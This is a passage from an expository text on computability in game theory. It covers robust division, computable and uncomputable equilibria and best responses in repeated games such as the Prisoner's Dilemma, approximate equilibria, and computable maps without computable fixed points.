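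Pauly proved that robust division is strictly harder than choosing the largest of several numbers. To see that it is at least as hard, suppose that at least one of two non-negative numbers a and b is 0, and the task is to name one that is. Robustly dividing a by a + b gives 0 if only a is 0, and 1 if only b is 0. A machine can read the quotient until it is sure that the quotient is either below 1, which means a is 0, or above 0, which means b is 0.

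For the other direction, suppose a machine could do robust division with the help of an oracle that picks one of n options. While the oracle's answer stays the same, the machine's output must vary continuously with x and y. Let the inputs shrink towards x = y = 0 along n + 1 lines, on which the quotients are 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on up to 1/(n + 1). There are more lines than options, so some option must be a correct answer arbitrarily close to zero on two of the lines. Approximations of x and y can never rule it out at zero itself. With that option, the machine's output would have to approach two different quotients at once, which is impossible. A finite list of options is therefore not enough for robust division, whose result could lie anywhere in an interval.

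Some games need more than one robust division, but a finite number is always enough. Pauly considers each set of actions that the players might use in equilibrium. Once that set is fixed, the equilibrium conditions of a two-player game are linear inequalities, and a standard method, Fourier–Motzkin elimination, solves them by removing one unknown at a time. In this method, a machine can't test whether numbers are positive or negative, compare them, or divide by numbers that may be 0. Pauly rearranges the method so that no division depends on the result of another, which lets an oracle perform them all in parallel.

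Conversely, solving one large game can perform many divisions. If two players play two games at once and each adds up their payoffs from both, any equilibrium of the combined game contains an equilibrium of each part. Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is therefore equivalent to doing finitely many robust divisions in parallel, with the number depending on the size of the game.

With rational payoffs, the problem is easier for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and for correlated equilibria, in which the players' random choices need not be independent. Pauly found that here both have the same degree of difficulty as the original problem. Simplifying the game first by iterated elimination of dominated strategies, a textbook method that repeatedly deletes actions that another action makes redundant, does not help either. This method is strictly less computable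 than finding an equilibrium, because it requires deciding whether a number is exactly 0.

For three or more players, the equilibrium conditions are polynomial rather than linear, and the problem's exact degree of noncomputability was still unknown when Crook and Pauly studied it in 2021. They showed that two rounds of parallel robust divisions suffice, where the second round may use the results of the first. A machine could therefore solve a game with many players if an oracle solved two suitable two-player games for it, one after the other. Crook and Pauly thought one round was probably enough but could not prove it.

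### A machine for every game, but no machine for all games

These results are consistent with Prasad's theorem that every finite game with computable payoffs has an equilibrium with computable probabilities. Robust division shows why. Suppose x and y are computable numbers. If y is 0, a machine that prints 0 forever gives a correct answer. If y is positive, a machine with a positive lower bound for y built into its program can compute x/y. One of these two machines is right, even if nobody can tell which. Pauly used this to obtain the two-player case of the theorem, because if one problem reduces to another that has computable answers for computable inputs, the first problem has them too.

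The Tarski–Seidenberg argument covers any number of players. As *Algorithmic Rationality* sets it out, the unknowns are the probabilities that each player gives to each action, and they form an equilibrium exactly when they satisfy three kinds of conditions:

- Every probability is at least 0.
- Each player's probabilities add up to 1.
- For each player and each action a, the player's expected payoff is at least what the player would get by always choosing a against the others' strategies.

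An expected payoff is a sum of products of probabilities and payoffs, so a Nash equilibrium is defined by finitely many polynomial conditions with computable coefficients. Nash's theorem and the transfer principle then give a computable equilibrium if the computable numbers form a real closed field. One requirement is that every polynomial of odd degree with computable coefficients has a computable root.

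To see why such a root exists, suppose the polynomial's leading coefficient is not 0. The polynomial is then negative far out on one side and positive far out on the other. Starting with a point on each side, a machine can repeatedly shrink the interval between them, testing only points where the value is clearly not 0. Such points are always available because the polynomial has finitely many roots. But this method requires the degree, and it may never be possible to determine from approximations whether a leading coefficient is 0. For example, the equation yt = x has degree 1 in t if y is positive, but the term containing t vanishes if y is 0. The transfer principle does not address this difficulty because it only guarantees that a solution exists.

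Once the probabilities are computable, a machine can choose actions with those probabilities by flipping coins, as in the earlier example with probability 1/3. For more than two actions, *Algorithmic Rationality* divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece per action, and the machine flips coins until the results determine which piece its random number lies in. This also requires comparing real numbers, but ties are harmless here because a random number falls exactly on a boundary with probability 0. In a mixed equilibrium, however, the actions a player mixes between always have equal payoffs, so a machine comparing those payoffs always faces a tie.

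Prasad proved that no single algorithm can find an equilibrium of every such game. The proof uses a computable sequence of games whose equilibria do not form a computable sequence. The opponents described above give a simple example. Let game e have one player, who receives opponent e's probability of heads for choosing heads and its probability of tails for choosing tails. One program can approximate the payoffs in all of these games, and each game has an optimal strategy that needs no calculation. But no algorithm can find an optimal strategy for every e, even with access to the programs that generate the payoffs, because it would then best-respond to every one of those opponents, which is impossible.

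This result doesn't apply to games with a unique equilibrium. A machine can divide the space of profiles into small boxes and use approximate payoffs to rule out those that contain no equilibrium, because at every profile in such a box some player could gain at least some fixed amount by changing strategy. As the boxes get smaller, the remaining ones close in on the equilibrium. If a game has several equilibria, boxes remain around all of them. In some of these games, such as the one whose payoffs are all 0, a slight change in the payoffs could eliminate any particular equilibrium, so the machine can't safely commit to one.

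Crook and Pauly point out that a machine can also compute a player's equilibrium payoff whenever that payoff is the same in every equilibrium. Nash noted in 1950 that payoffs have this property in all two-player zero-sum games. In the division game, player 1's equilibrium payoff is x(y − x)/y when y is positive. It is never more than y/4, so it approaches 0 as y does, whether or not the quotient x/y converges. A machine can therefore compute the players' equilibrium payoffs in such a game without being able to compute their equilibrium strategies.

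Crook and Pauly also considered more permissive kinds of machine. One kind may erase everything it has printed and start again, but only finitely many times. For robust division, the machine prints 0 until it finds that y is positive, then erases this and prints x/y. Such machines can find an equilibrium of every finite game, and the size of the game gives a limit on how many restarts they need.

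A machine may also guess by flipping coins. In robust division, it can guess with equal probability that y is 0 or that y is positive. If it guesses 0, it prints 0 and gives up if y turns out to be positive. If it guesses positive, it waits for proof that y is positive and then computes x/y. This succeeds with probability at least 1/2, but if y is 0 and the machine guessed positive, it waits forever and never detects the mistake. Alternatively, it can print random digits until it has proof that y is positive, then check whether they fit x/y and report a failure if they don't. This detects every mistake, but the chance of success may be arbitrarily small, because the longer the proof takes, the more random digits have to fit. Crook and Pauly show that the same trade-off holds for finding equilibria. A guessing machine can have a known minimum chance of success or be certain to detect a wrong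 guess, but not both.

None of these machines solves the problem of a player that has to act. A machine that can still erase its answer never signals that the answer is final, and a player can't use a revised probability after putting down its coin.

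## Can a computable strategy leave its opponent with no computable best reply?

The failures in the previous section came from payoffs and probabilities that a machine can read only as approximations. In a finite game with whole-number payoffs, a machine that is given its opponent's action can try every reply and choose the best. But it cannot try every reply in a game with infinitely many actions or rounds. In some of these games, no machine can play optimally, even though a machine can calculate every payoff exactly.

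### Infinitely many actions

Michael Rabin published an early example in 1957. Tashiro (1997), in *Computational Playability of Backward-Induction Solutions and Nash Equilibria*, describes the game, which has three moves:

1. Player 1 chooses a whole number x.
2. Player 2 sees x and chooses a whole number y.
3. Player 1 sees y and chooses a whole number z.

Player 1 wins if h(z) = x + y, where h is a fixed computable function, and otherwise player 2 wins. Because h is computable, a program can always determine the winner. Player 2 wins by choosing y so that x + y is a number that h never outputs. Rabin chose an h that misses infinitely many numbers, but no program can list infinitely many of them.

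Whatever x is, some larger number is missing from the outputs of h, so player 2 has a winning strategy. But no winning strategy is computable, so in Rabin's words "it is impossible to supply him with effective instructions". Suppose a winning strategy were computable, and let τ(x) be its reply to x. A program could then list x + τ(x) for x = 0, 1, 2, and so on. Every number on the list would be missing from the outputs of h, and the list would contain infinitely many different numbers because x + τ(x) is at least x. But no program can produce such a list.

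To build a suitable h, one can number all the programs that list numbers and run them side by side. The first number greater than 2e that program e lists becomes an output of h. Any program that lists infinitely many numbers then lists at least one output of h, so it can't list only numbers that h misses. But h misses more than half of the numbers from 1 up to any limit, because only programs numbered below half the limit can contribute an output in that range.

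If player 1 knows the program for player 2's strategy τ, it can search through all pairs (x, z) until it finds one with h(z) = x + τ(x). The search succeeds because τ is not a winning strategy. A computable player 1 can therefore beat any computable player 2 whose program it knows, even though player 2 is the one with a winning strategy.

Tashiro constructed a game with two moves. Player 1 chooses a whole number x, then player 2 sees it and chooses a whole number y. Both want a low score. Player 2 scores x if y encodes a complete record of program x running on input x until it stops, and x + y + 1 otherwise. Player 1's score follows the same rule with x and y exchanged. Backward induction solves such a game by first finding player 2's best reply to each x, then finding player 1's best x given those replies.

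If program x stops on input x, player 2's best reply is the code for the record of that run, which scores x. If the program never stops, the best reply is 0, which scores x + 1. A machine that computed the best reply to every x could solve the halting problem by checking whether the reply encodes such a record. Player 2's backward-induction strategy is therefore not computable. But player 2 can do nearly as well by always choosing 0, which is at most one point worse than the best reply.

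Tashiro also shows that an algorithm can decide whether a given pair of numbers is a Nash equilibrium of the game. The pair (0, 0) is one, because program 0 has no completed runs under Tashiro's coding. In any other equilibrium, each number must encode a completed run of the program that the other number identifies, which a machine can check. But these equilibria are for the version where the players choose at the same time. Player 2 then needs a best reply to only one x, while backward induction requires a best reply to every x.

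Tashiro's *Computability of Nash Equilibrium* (2003) gives a game with computable payoffs that has equilibria, but no algorithm can decide whether a given pair of actions is an equilibrium or list all the pairs that are. Algorithms can do both if the payoffs are polynomials with rational coefficients that never exceed some bound.

### A test hidden in the Prisoner's Dilemma

A computable strategy can leave its opponent with no computable best reply when the game has infinitely many rounds, even if each player has only two actions. In a repeated game, the players play the same stage game every round and see all past actions. A strategy gives the next action for every possible history, and it is computable if some machine, given any history, halts and outputs that action. Each machine takes the history as input, not the other's source code, so the endless mutual simulation described earlier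 does not arise.

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. These are the payoffs that Fortnow and Whang use in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, with player 1's first:

| | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: defect |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1: defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose each player wants the highest long-run average payoff, defined as the limit of the average over the first T rounds as T grows, or the lower limit if the averages don't converge. Knoblauch (1994), in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, constructed two computable strategies for player 2. One has no best response at all, and the other has a best response but no computable one.

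*A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) gives a simple strategy of the first kind. Player 2 defects until player 1 first defects. If that happens in round t, player 2 then defects in every later round whose number is a multiple of t + 1 and cooperates in the rest. Player 1 does best by always defecting after round t, which gives a long-run average of 4 − 3/(t + 1). That is 2.5 for t = 1, 3.7 for t = 9 and 3.97 for t = 99. Player 1 can always get a higher average by first defecting later, but never defecting earns 0, so player 1 has no best reply.

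For the second kind, player 2 needs questions that no machine can always answer correctly, and a way to catch wrong answers. The halting problem does not work here, because player 1 could always answer "yes" when asked whether a program stops, and no finite run of the program would prove that answer wrong.

Dargaj and Simonsen instead use two sets of programs, a method that Nachbar and Zame had already applied to repeated games. Set A contains the programs that stop with output 0 when given their own number, and set B contains those that stop with any other output. No program can answer "A" for every program in A, "B" for every program in B, and one or the other for every remaining program. The proof is again by diagonalization. Suppose program k did this, using output 1 for "A" and 0 for "B". Given its own number, k would answer wrongly, because output 0 means "B" but puts k in A, and output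 1 means "A" but puts k in B.

Player 2 can turn this into a strategy for the Prisoner's Dilemma:

1. Rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are tests. In round 2ᵗ, player 1 answers "A" for program t by cooperating, or "B" by defecting.
2. Before each round, player 2 runs the programs from all past tests for a number of steps that grows as the game goes on.
3. If one of those programs has stopped and player 1's answer was wrong, player 2 defects in this round and every later one.
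4. Otherwise, player 2 cooperates.

Each round takes a finite calculation, so the strategy is computable. If player 1 answers every test correctly and defects in all other rounds, player 2 never stops cooperating. Player 1's long-run average is then 4, the highest payoff in the table, because the tests become too rare to affect it (only 19 of the first million rounds are tests). A player with a halting oracle could play this way.

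A computable player 1 must eventually give a wrong answer about a program that stops. Otherwise a machine could separate A from B by simulating the two strategies up to round 2ᵗ and reading off player 1's answer. Player 2 eventually finds the mistake and defects forever, so player 1's average payoff is at most 1. Every computable response therefore earns on average at least 3 less than the best response.

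Flipping coins does not help player 1. If a coin-flipping machine passed every test with probability 0.6, a deterministic machine could approximate its probabilities and use them to separate the two sets, which is impossible.

One objection is that player 2 is too unforgiving. A single mistake ruins player 1's prospects, and once the punishment begins, no strategy does better than always defecting. Fortnow and Whang designed a strategy for player 2 that avoids this. It runs in phases, each about as long as all the earlier ones together. Player 2 assigns each phase a program i, an earlier test round and a number of steps k. Player 2 defects throughout the phase if program i, given the history before the test round, takes exactly k steps to output the action that player 1 actually took in that round. Otherwise player 2 cooperates throughout the phase.

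If player 1 follows any program, player 2 punishes it in infinitely many phases. At the end of each such phase, player 1's average is at most about 2.5, halfway between 4 and 1. A player who knew what every program would do could choose the opposite action in the increasingly rare tests, defect in all other rounds and average 4. Because the punishments recur forever, every computable strategy falls at least 1.5 short of the best average still possible, even after a finite grace period in which early mistakes don't count. Player 2's machine needs only polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the round number.

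### Which games allow such strategies?

For long-run averages, Dargaj and Simonsen show that the answer depends on the highest payoff and the minmax payoff in player 1's payoff table. The minmax payoff is the lowest payoff that player 2 can hold player 1 to by choosing an action, given that player 1 plays a best response to it.

If the two numbers are equal, player 1 has a computable best response to every computable strategy. In Matching Pennies both are 1, because player 1 can get 1 against either heads or tails by matching it. Player 2 therefore cannot reward or punish past behaviour, so player 1 can best respond by calculating player 2's next action from the history and matching it in every round.

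If the two numbers differ and player 1 has at least two actions, player 2 has computable strategies of both of Knoblauch's kinds. This applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the numbers are 4 and 1.

But player 2 may have no reason to use such a strategy. In the test above, player 2 averages 0 against a player 1 who answers correctly and otherwise defects, while always defecting would earn at least 1. Dargaj and Simonsen also show that such a strategy can be part of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game exactly when player 1 has at least two actions and some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game gives player 1 more than the minmax payoff.

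The proof starts from an equilibrium with computable strategies and adds tests for player 1 in rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can cooperate in all the other rounds and get an average payoff of 3. Player 2 responds to a wrong answer by defecting forever, and player 1 does the same if player 2 stops cooperating outside the tests. Neither player can gain by deviating, but player 1's strategy must answer the tests correctly, which makes it uncomputable.

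Two machines cannot play this equilibrium, but they can play others, such as the one in which each cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. The theorem means that no machine can play a best response to every computable strategy, or even to every one that a rational opponent might use.

The same condition applies to subgame-perfect equilibria, in which the strategies remain in equilibrium after every possible history. Here player 2 cannot punish forever, so a punishment that begins around round T lasts until about round T², long enough to pull player 1's average close to the minmax payoff. A best response may now include finitely many mistakes, because they do not affect the long-run average. It is still not computable, because if it were, a programmer could correct those mistakes with a built-in list and again obtain a machine that separates A from B.

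The game of Deadlock meets the first condition but not the equilibrium condition. With typical payoffs, it looks like this:

| | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: defect |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: cooperate | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1: defect | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Player 1's best payoff is 3 if player 2 cooperates and 2 if player 2 defects, so player 1's highest payoff is 3 and the minmax payoff is 2. Because these two payoffs differ, player 2 has a computable strategy to which player 1 has no computable best response.

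An equilibrium containing the strategy would have to give player 1 an average above 2 and player 2 an average of at least 2, since player 2 can get that much by always defecting. But in every cell of the payoff table, twice player 1's payoff plus player 2's payoff is at most 6. If player 2 averages at least 2, player 1 averages at most 2, so no equilibrium meets the condition. An algorithm can check both conditions quickly for any payoff table with rational entries.

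### Discounted payoffs

Many models of repeated games discount payoffs instead of taking long-run averages. They multiply the payoff in round k by δᵏ⁻¹, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1, so later rounds count for less. Multiplying the total by 1 − δ makes a constant payoff of 1 per round worth 1 overall.

Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, proved that in a large class of discounted games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, some strategies that a Turing machine can play have no best response that a Turing machine can play. They had asked whether Turing machines avoid a problem with finite automata. Every strategy that an automaton can play has a best response that an automaton can play, but there may be no automaton that can find it. A Turing machine can always find it.

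A small game that Fortnow and Whang use in another proof shows how this can happen. Player 1 chooses a or b, but only player 2's choice affects the payoffs. Player 1 gets 1 if player 2 chooses "reward" and 0 otherwise. Player 2 always gets 0.

In each round t, player 1 classifies program t as "A" or "B" by choosing a or b. Player 2 rewards player 1 until it catches a wrong answer, then stops permanently. Player 1 earns a discounted payoff of 1 if all its answers are correct. If the last reward comes in round T, the payoff is 1 − δᵀ, which is less than 1 for every T. Every best response must therefore separate A from B, which no machine can do.

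For discounted games in general, *Discounted Repeated Games Having Computable Strategies with No Computable Best Response* (2022) gives the first necessary and sufficient conditions for a computable strategy with no computable best response to be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium for all discount factors above some threshold. The conditions require the repeated game to have a Nash equilibrium whose discounted payoffs satisfy certain relations with the stage game's minmax payoffs. An algorithm can check these conditions in polynomial time.

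Under discounting, an exact best response to a computable strategy may be uncomputable, but an ε-best response, which comes within ε of the highest possible payoff, is always computable. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) explains how a machine can find one. The machine picks a number of rounds N so large that everything after round N is worth less than ε. It then simulates the opponent against every possible sequence of N actions and chooses the sequence with the highest payoff. It can stay close to optimal after every history by planning again as the game continues.

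In the reward game with δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, player 1 only needs to plan 44 rounds ahead. Player 1 doesn't have to solve an undecidable problem, because only mistakes that player 2 catches in those 44 rounds matter. The search can still be impractical. With δ = 0.99, player 1 must plan 459 rounds ahead and compare 2⁴⁵⁹ sequences.

This method fails for long-run averages because no finite number of rounds affects the payoff, so two strategies can agree for a billion rounds and still have very different averages. In the Prisoner's Dilemma test, every computable response averages at most 1 while the best response averages 4, so no computable response is an ε-best response for any ε below 3.

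Fortnow and Whang obtain similar negative results for discounted games, but they evaluate a fixed strategy as the discount factor δ approaches 1. The number of rounds that matter then grows without limit, so no fixed planning horizon is long enough.

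## How far do approximately best replies get?

In a long game, discounting lets a machine come within ε of the best response to a computable strategy. Allowing an error of ε also helps in a one-round game. The exact best response there jumps when actions tie, and no machine can compute a function that jumps. A player who accepts a small loss can use a continuous response instead.

### Replacing the jump with a ramp

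In Matching Pennies, player 1's best response jumps from tails to heads as q, player 2's probability of heads, passes 1/2. A ramp of half-width δ replaces this jump with a gradual change. Player 1 always plays tails if q is below 1/2 − δ and always plays heads if q is above 1/2 + δ. In between, player 1 plays heads with probability

p = 1/2 + (q − 1/2)/(2δ).

The slope of the ramp is 1/(2δ), so a narrower ramp is steeper. With δ = 0.05 the slope is 10, and player 1 answers q = 0.52 with p = 0.7. The rule uses only arithmetic and a cut-off at 0 and 1, so a machine can compute p from approximations of q without determining whether q is exactly 1/2.

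To see what the ramp costs, let q = 1/2 + x, with x between 0 and δ. Heads then earns 2x more than tails, and player 1 mistakenly plays tails with probability 1/2 − x/(2δ). The expected loss is the product of the two:

2x × (1/2 − x/(2δ)) = x(1 − x/δ).

The loss is 0 both at the tie, where the two actions are equally good, and at the edge of the ramp, where player 1 always plays heads. It is greatest halfway between, at x = δ/2, where it equals δ/4. The same holds for q below 1/2. With δ = 0.05, the loss is therefore at most 0.0125, whatever player 2 does.

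A similar rule works for any number of actions. The machine gives each action a weight of δ minus the amount by which its payoff falls short of the best one, or 0 if the result is negative. It then divides each weight by their sum to get the probabilities. The best action always has weight δ, so the sum is never 0. With payoffs of 1, 0.98 and 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the weights are 0.05, 0.03 and 0, and the probabilities are 5/8, 3/8 and 0. The rule only uses actions with payoffs less than δ below the best, so it loses less than δ.

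### Where two ramps meet

If both players use ramps, their ramps define a continuous map from the square of profiles to itself. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that this map has a fixed point, where each player's probability is their ramp's response to the other's. In Matching Pennies the fixed point is the exact equilibrium, p = q = 1/2, because each ramp gives 1/2 at the tie. In most games it is slightly away from the equilibrium.

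Suppose player 1 gets 2 for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails, while player 2 gets 1 for any mismatch.

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: heads | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1: tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Heads earns player 1 2q and tails earns 1 − q, so player 1 has a tie at q = 1/3. Player 2 has a tie at p = 1/2, as before. The exact equilibrium is therefore p = 1/2 and q = 1/3. With δ = 0.05, the ramps around these ties are

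p = 1/2 + 10(q − 1/3) and q = 1/2 − 10(p − 1/2).

Substituting the first into the second gives q − 1/3 = 1/6 − 100(q − 1/3), so q − 1/3 = 1/606. The ramps meet at about p = 0.5165 and q = 0.335.

At that point, heads gives player 1 about 0.005 more than tails, so player 1 loses about 0.002 by playing tails with probability 0.4835. Tails gives player 2 about 0.033 more than heads, so player 2 loses about 0.011 by playing heads with probability 0.335. The profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium for ε = 0.012. Player 2 loses more because the equilibrium requires player 2 to play heads with probability 1/3, while player 2's ramp gives 1/2 at the tie. p has to move off the tie to bring player 2's probability down to about 1/3.

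Narrower ramps reduce both losses. With δ = 0.005 the ramps meet at about p = 0.5017 and q = 0.3334, and player 2 loses only 0.001.

### The precision regress

The calculation above found the meeting point by solving two equations from outside the game. Each machine could instead compute its own probability by approximating the other's. Player 1's machine would run player 2's program to approximate q, and that program would run player 1's to approximate p. The earlier simulations never stopped because each had to wait for an exact answer. Here each machine needs only an approximation, so the nesting could end at a level where a guess is accurate enough.

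With ramps of slope 10, that never happens. An error in q causes an error ten times as large in p. To find p within 0.01, player 1's machine needs q within 0.001, for which it needs p within 0.0001, and so on without end.

Cutting off the nesting with a guess does not help either. In Matching Pennies, suppose the innermost level guesses p = 0.51, which is nearly right. The ramps of slope 10 turn this into q = 0.4, then p = 0, q = 1, p = 1, q = 0 and p = 0 again. Player 1's choice of heads or tails then depends only on the depth at which the nesting stopped.

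A ramp of slope 1/2 halves errors instead. To find p within 0.01, the machine needs q within 0.02, which requires p within 0.04, and so on through 0.08, 0.16 and 0.32 to 0.64. At this seventh level it can guess 1/2, which is within 0.5 of every probability.

But a slope of 1/2 means δ = 1, and the loss in Matching Pennies can then reach 0.25. If player 2 always plays heads, player 1's ramp gives p = 0.75, so player 1 misses a certain win a quarter of the time. In the biased game, the two slopes compare as follows:

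| Slope of both ramps | Meeting point (p, q) | Player 1's loss | Player 2's loss | Does the nesting end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.567, 0.467 | 0.173 | 0.062 | yes |
| 10 | 0.5165, 0.335 | 0.002 | 0.011 | no |

If both players use the same slope, the nesting ends only if the slope is below 1, which means δ is above 1/2. In Matching Pennies the worst-case loss is then more than 1/8. The players could use different slopes, as long as the product of the two is below 1. For example, player 1 could keep a slope of 10 if player 2's slope were 1/20. But player 2 would then hardly respond at all, and would lose 0.475 against a player 1 who always plays heads, compared with 0.5 for flipping a fair coin.

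The regress is a fault in nested approximation. A machine given both ramps can solve the equations as above for any slopes.

### Computing an approximate equilibrium

Prasad proved that approximate equilibria and error-prone responses are computable, even though exact best responses may not be. Ramps are one example of an error-prone response. For approximate equilibria, a simple search is enough:

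1. Go through all the profiles whose probabilities are fractions.
2. For each profile, calculate to within ε/4 how much each player could gain by switching to each action.
3. Stop at the first profile where all these estimates are below 3ε/4.

The search stops at a profile where no player can gain ε or more by changing strategy. It must stop, because rounding an exact equilibrium finely enough gives a profile whose probabilities are fractions and where every possible gain is below ε/2. Approximate payoffs are enough, because the machine may either accept or reject a profile close to the threshold. A single program therefore works for every finite game, which is impossible for exact equilibria.

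Prasad (1999) notes in *Computability and Robustness of Equilibrium in Finite Games* that algorithms of the kind introduced by the economist Herbert Scarf find approximate equilibria. These algorithms search systematically for approximate fixed points by dividing the space of profiles into small pieces.

Fractions also avoid the awkward numbers that exact equilibria can require. *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025) cites four-player games, found by Orzech and Rinard, whose only equilibrium uses probabilities that can't be written using whole numbers, basic arithmetic and roots such as square or cube roots.

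A computable search can still be slow. If two players have ten actions each and the search uses steps of 0.01, each player has about four trillion mixed strategies. Better algorithms exist, but *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* also reports that finding an ε-Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even for two players, if ε has to shrink as the number of actions grows. PPAD is a class of search problems that includes finding approximate Brouwer fixed points. Crook and Pauly note that researchers widely believe its hardest problems have no efficient algorithm.

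An approximate equilibrium may also be far from every exact one. Suppose a single player gets 1 for going left and 0.99 for going right. Always going right is an ε-Nash equilibrium for ε = 0.01, but the only exact equilibrium is always going left. Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues point out in *On Nash-Equilibria of Approximation-Stable Games* that such gaps may make it impossible to predict how people will play, so they study games in which all ε-Nash equilibria lie close to an exact one.

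Matching Pennies is such a game. Let p = 1/2 + u and q = 1/2 + v. Player 1 could gain |v| − 2uv by switching, and player 2 could gain |u| + 2uv. These gains add up to |u| + |v|, so in an ε-Nash equilibrium the two probabilities differ from 1/2 by at most 2ε in total.

Yannakakis (2008) stresses in *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* that the computational task must be defined precisely, because some tasks can be harder than others. Given approximate payoffs, a machine can always find a profile where no player gains much by switching, but it cannot always find one close to an exact equilibrium, even in the one-player game with a choice between left and right.

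Two players who run the same search on the same approximations stop at the same profile, so they also avoid choosing different equilibria. Neither predicts the other by simulating it, and the guarantee holds only if both use the same search. A player who wants the highest possible payoff would still have a reason to deviate. In the biased game, for example, player 2 could gain 0.011 at the meeting point of the steep ramps by always playing tails. Keeping to the profile makes sense for players who ignore such gains, or for whom the gain would not be worth the extra computing.

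### Continuous responses that never meet at a computable point

Ramps make each response computable and guarantee that a meeting point exists, but for continuous maps in general, that point need not be computable. Orevkov (1963), in *A constructive map of the square into itself*, and Baigger (1985), in *Die Nichtkonstruktivität des Brouwerschen Fixpunktsatzes*, constructed computable maps of a square that move every computable point.

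It is easy to define a map whose only fixed point is uncomputable. *Computable counter-examples to the Brouwer fixed-point theorem* (Potgieter, 2008) gives the example of moving every point halfway towards an uncomputable point a. But this map is itself uncomputable, because computing it would require computing a. The difficulty is to find a computable map with no computable fixed points.

One way to do so uses the sets A and B from the Prisoner's Dilemma test. A contains the programs that stop with output 0 when given their own number, and B contains those that stop with any other output. Let the t-th binary digit of a number between 0 and 1 classify program t, with 0 for "A" and 1 for "B". Some numbers classify every program in the two sets correctly, but none of them is computable, because no machine can separate A from B.

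A machine can refute any other number by running programs until one stops and contradicts one of the number's digits. This also refutes the whole interval of numbers that begin with the same digits. The refuted intervals therefore cover all the computable numbers from 0 to 1, but leave some noncomputable ones uncovered. A point of the square counts as refuted once both its coordinates are, so every computable point is eventually refuted.

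As Potgieter describes it, Baigger's map is built in stages:

1. At each stage, the map moves points inside the refuted region towards a target, the lowest point on the diagonal that is not yet refuted. The movement shrinks to nothing near the edge of the region.
2. When the region grows, the map extends to the new part. Its direction turns gradually towards the new target, and it stays the same deep inside the old region.
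3. Later changes become smaller and smaller, so a machine can approximate the map anywhere after finitely many stages.

Every computable point is eventually deep inside the refuted region, so Baigger's map moves it. The targets converge to an uncomputable point that the map leaves fixed. Orevkov's earlier map is defined only at computable points. It sends each one to the edge of the square and then rotates the edge by 90 degrees, so no computable point stays in place. Baigger's map is continuous on the whole square, but Potgieter notes that no continuous map of the square can extend Orevkov's.

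The construction needs at least two dimensions, because on a line, a continuous map that moves one point right and another left must fix a point between them. Every computable continuous map of the interval from 0 to 1 to itself has a computable fixed point. Either the map fixes some fraction, which is computable, or a machine can compute whether the map moves each fraction left or right, and can close in on a fixed point by repeatedly halving the interval.

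This problem therefore doesn't arise for two players with two actions each. If player 1's response to q is r₁(q) and player 2's response to p is r₂(p), then p and q are responses to each other when q = r₂(p) and p = r₁(r₂(p)). Such a p is a fixed point of a map from an interval to itself, so a computable one exists whenever the responses are computable and continuous.

When each player has three actions, computable response rules may have no computable meeting point. The mixed strategies over three actions form a triangle, which can be stretched into a square, so Baigger's map can serve as a response rule. If all the payoffs in a game are within ε of each other, every response is within ε of the best. Player 2 could then copy player 1's strategy while player 1 responds using Baigger's map. Both rules are continuous, computable and nearly optimal, but no pair of computable strategies satisfies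 both. The weighting rule described earlier avoids this problem if the payoffs and δ are computable, because its conditions can be written as polynomial equations and inequalities, and the Tarski–Seidenberg principle then gives a computable meeting point.

Limiting the steepness of the map helps only if the limit is strict enough. In *Connected Choice and the Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem*, Brattka, Le Roux and colleagues (2012) considered maps that never increase the distance between two points by more than a factor L. If L is below 1, repeating the map leads to its unique fixed point, just as the nesting ended for ramps of slope 1/2. If L is above 1, even if it is only 1.001, finding a fixed point is as hard as for continuous maps in general. They constructed a hard map with L = 6, then made it gentler by moving each point only a small fraction of the way to its image. The gentler map has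 the same fixed points, because a fraction of a move is zero only when the whole move is zero.

As Brattka, Le Roux and colleagues mention, Brouwer noticed that his theorem has a constructive approximate version. Even for Baigger's map, a machine can find, for any given ε > 0, a point that the map moves by less than ε. Players with such responses can therefore nearly satisfy both rules, although no computable profile satisfies them exactly.

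### Random bits and the option of giving up

One could also allow the machine to fail instead of accepting approximate equilibria. In *Probabilistic Computability and Choice*, Brattka, Gherardi and Hölzl (2013) studied machines that receive an endless sequence of random bits along with their input. Such a machine must either produce a correct answer or report failure after a finite time, and it must have a positive chance of success for every input. Computer scientists call this a Las Vegas algorithm.

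The answers also have infinitely many digits. In one of their examples, a variant of Matching Pennies, player 1 gets 1 for matching on heads, a for matching on tails and −1 otherwise, where a is between 0 and 1. Player 2 gets 1 for a mismatch and −1 for a match. In the only equilibrium, player 2 chooses heads with probability (1 + a)/(3 + a), and one can recover every digit of a from this probability.

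For yes-or-no problems, random bits do not expand what a machine can compute in principle, because an ordinary machine can trace the possible runs and take a majority vote. But a game may have many equilibria, and different random bits may lead to different ones, so there may be no majority.

Brattka, Gherardi and Hölzl proved that Las Vegas machines can find exact equilibria of all two-player games. The proof uses Pauly's result that finitely many robust divisions are enough. For each division, the machine prints random digits and gives up if it later finds that they do not fit the quotient. If it has printed ten binary digits before it finds that the divisor is positive, its chance of success is around one in a thousand. The machine can combine several such divisions because a combination of Las Vegas algorithms is also a Las Vegas algorithm.

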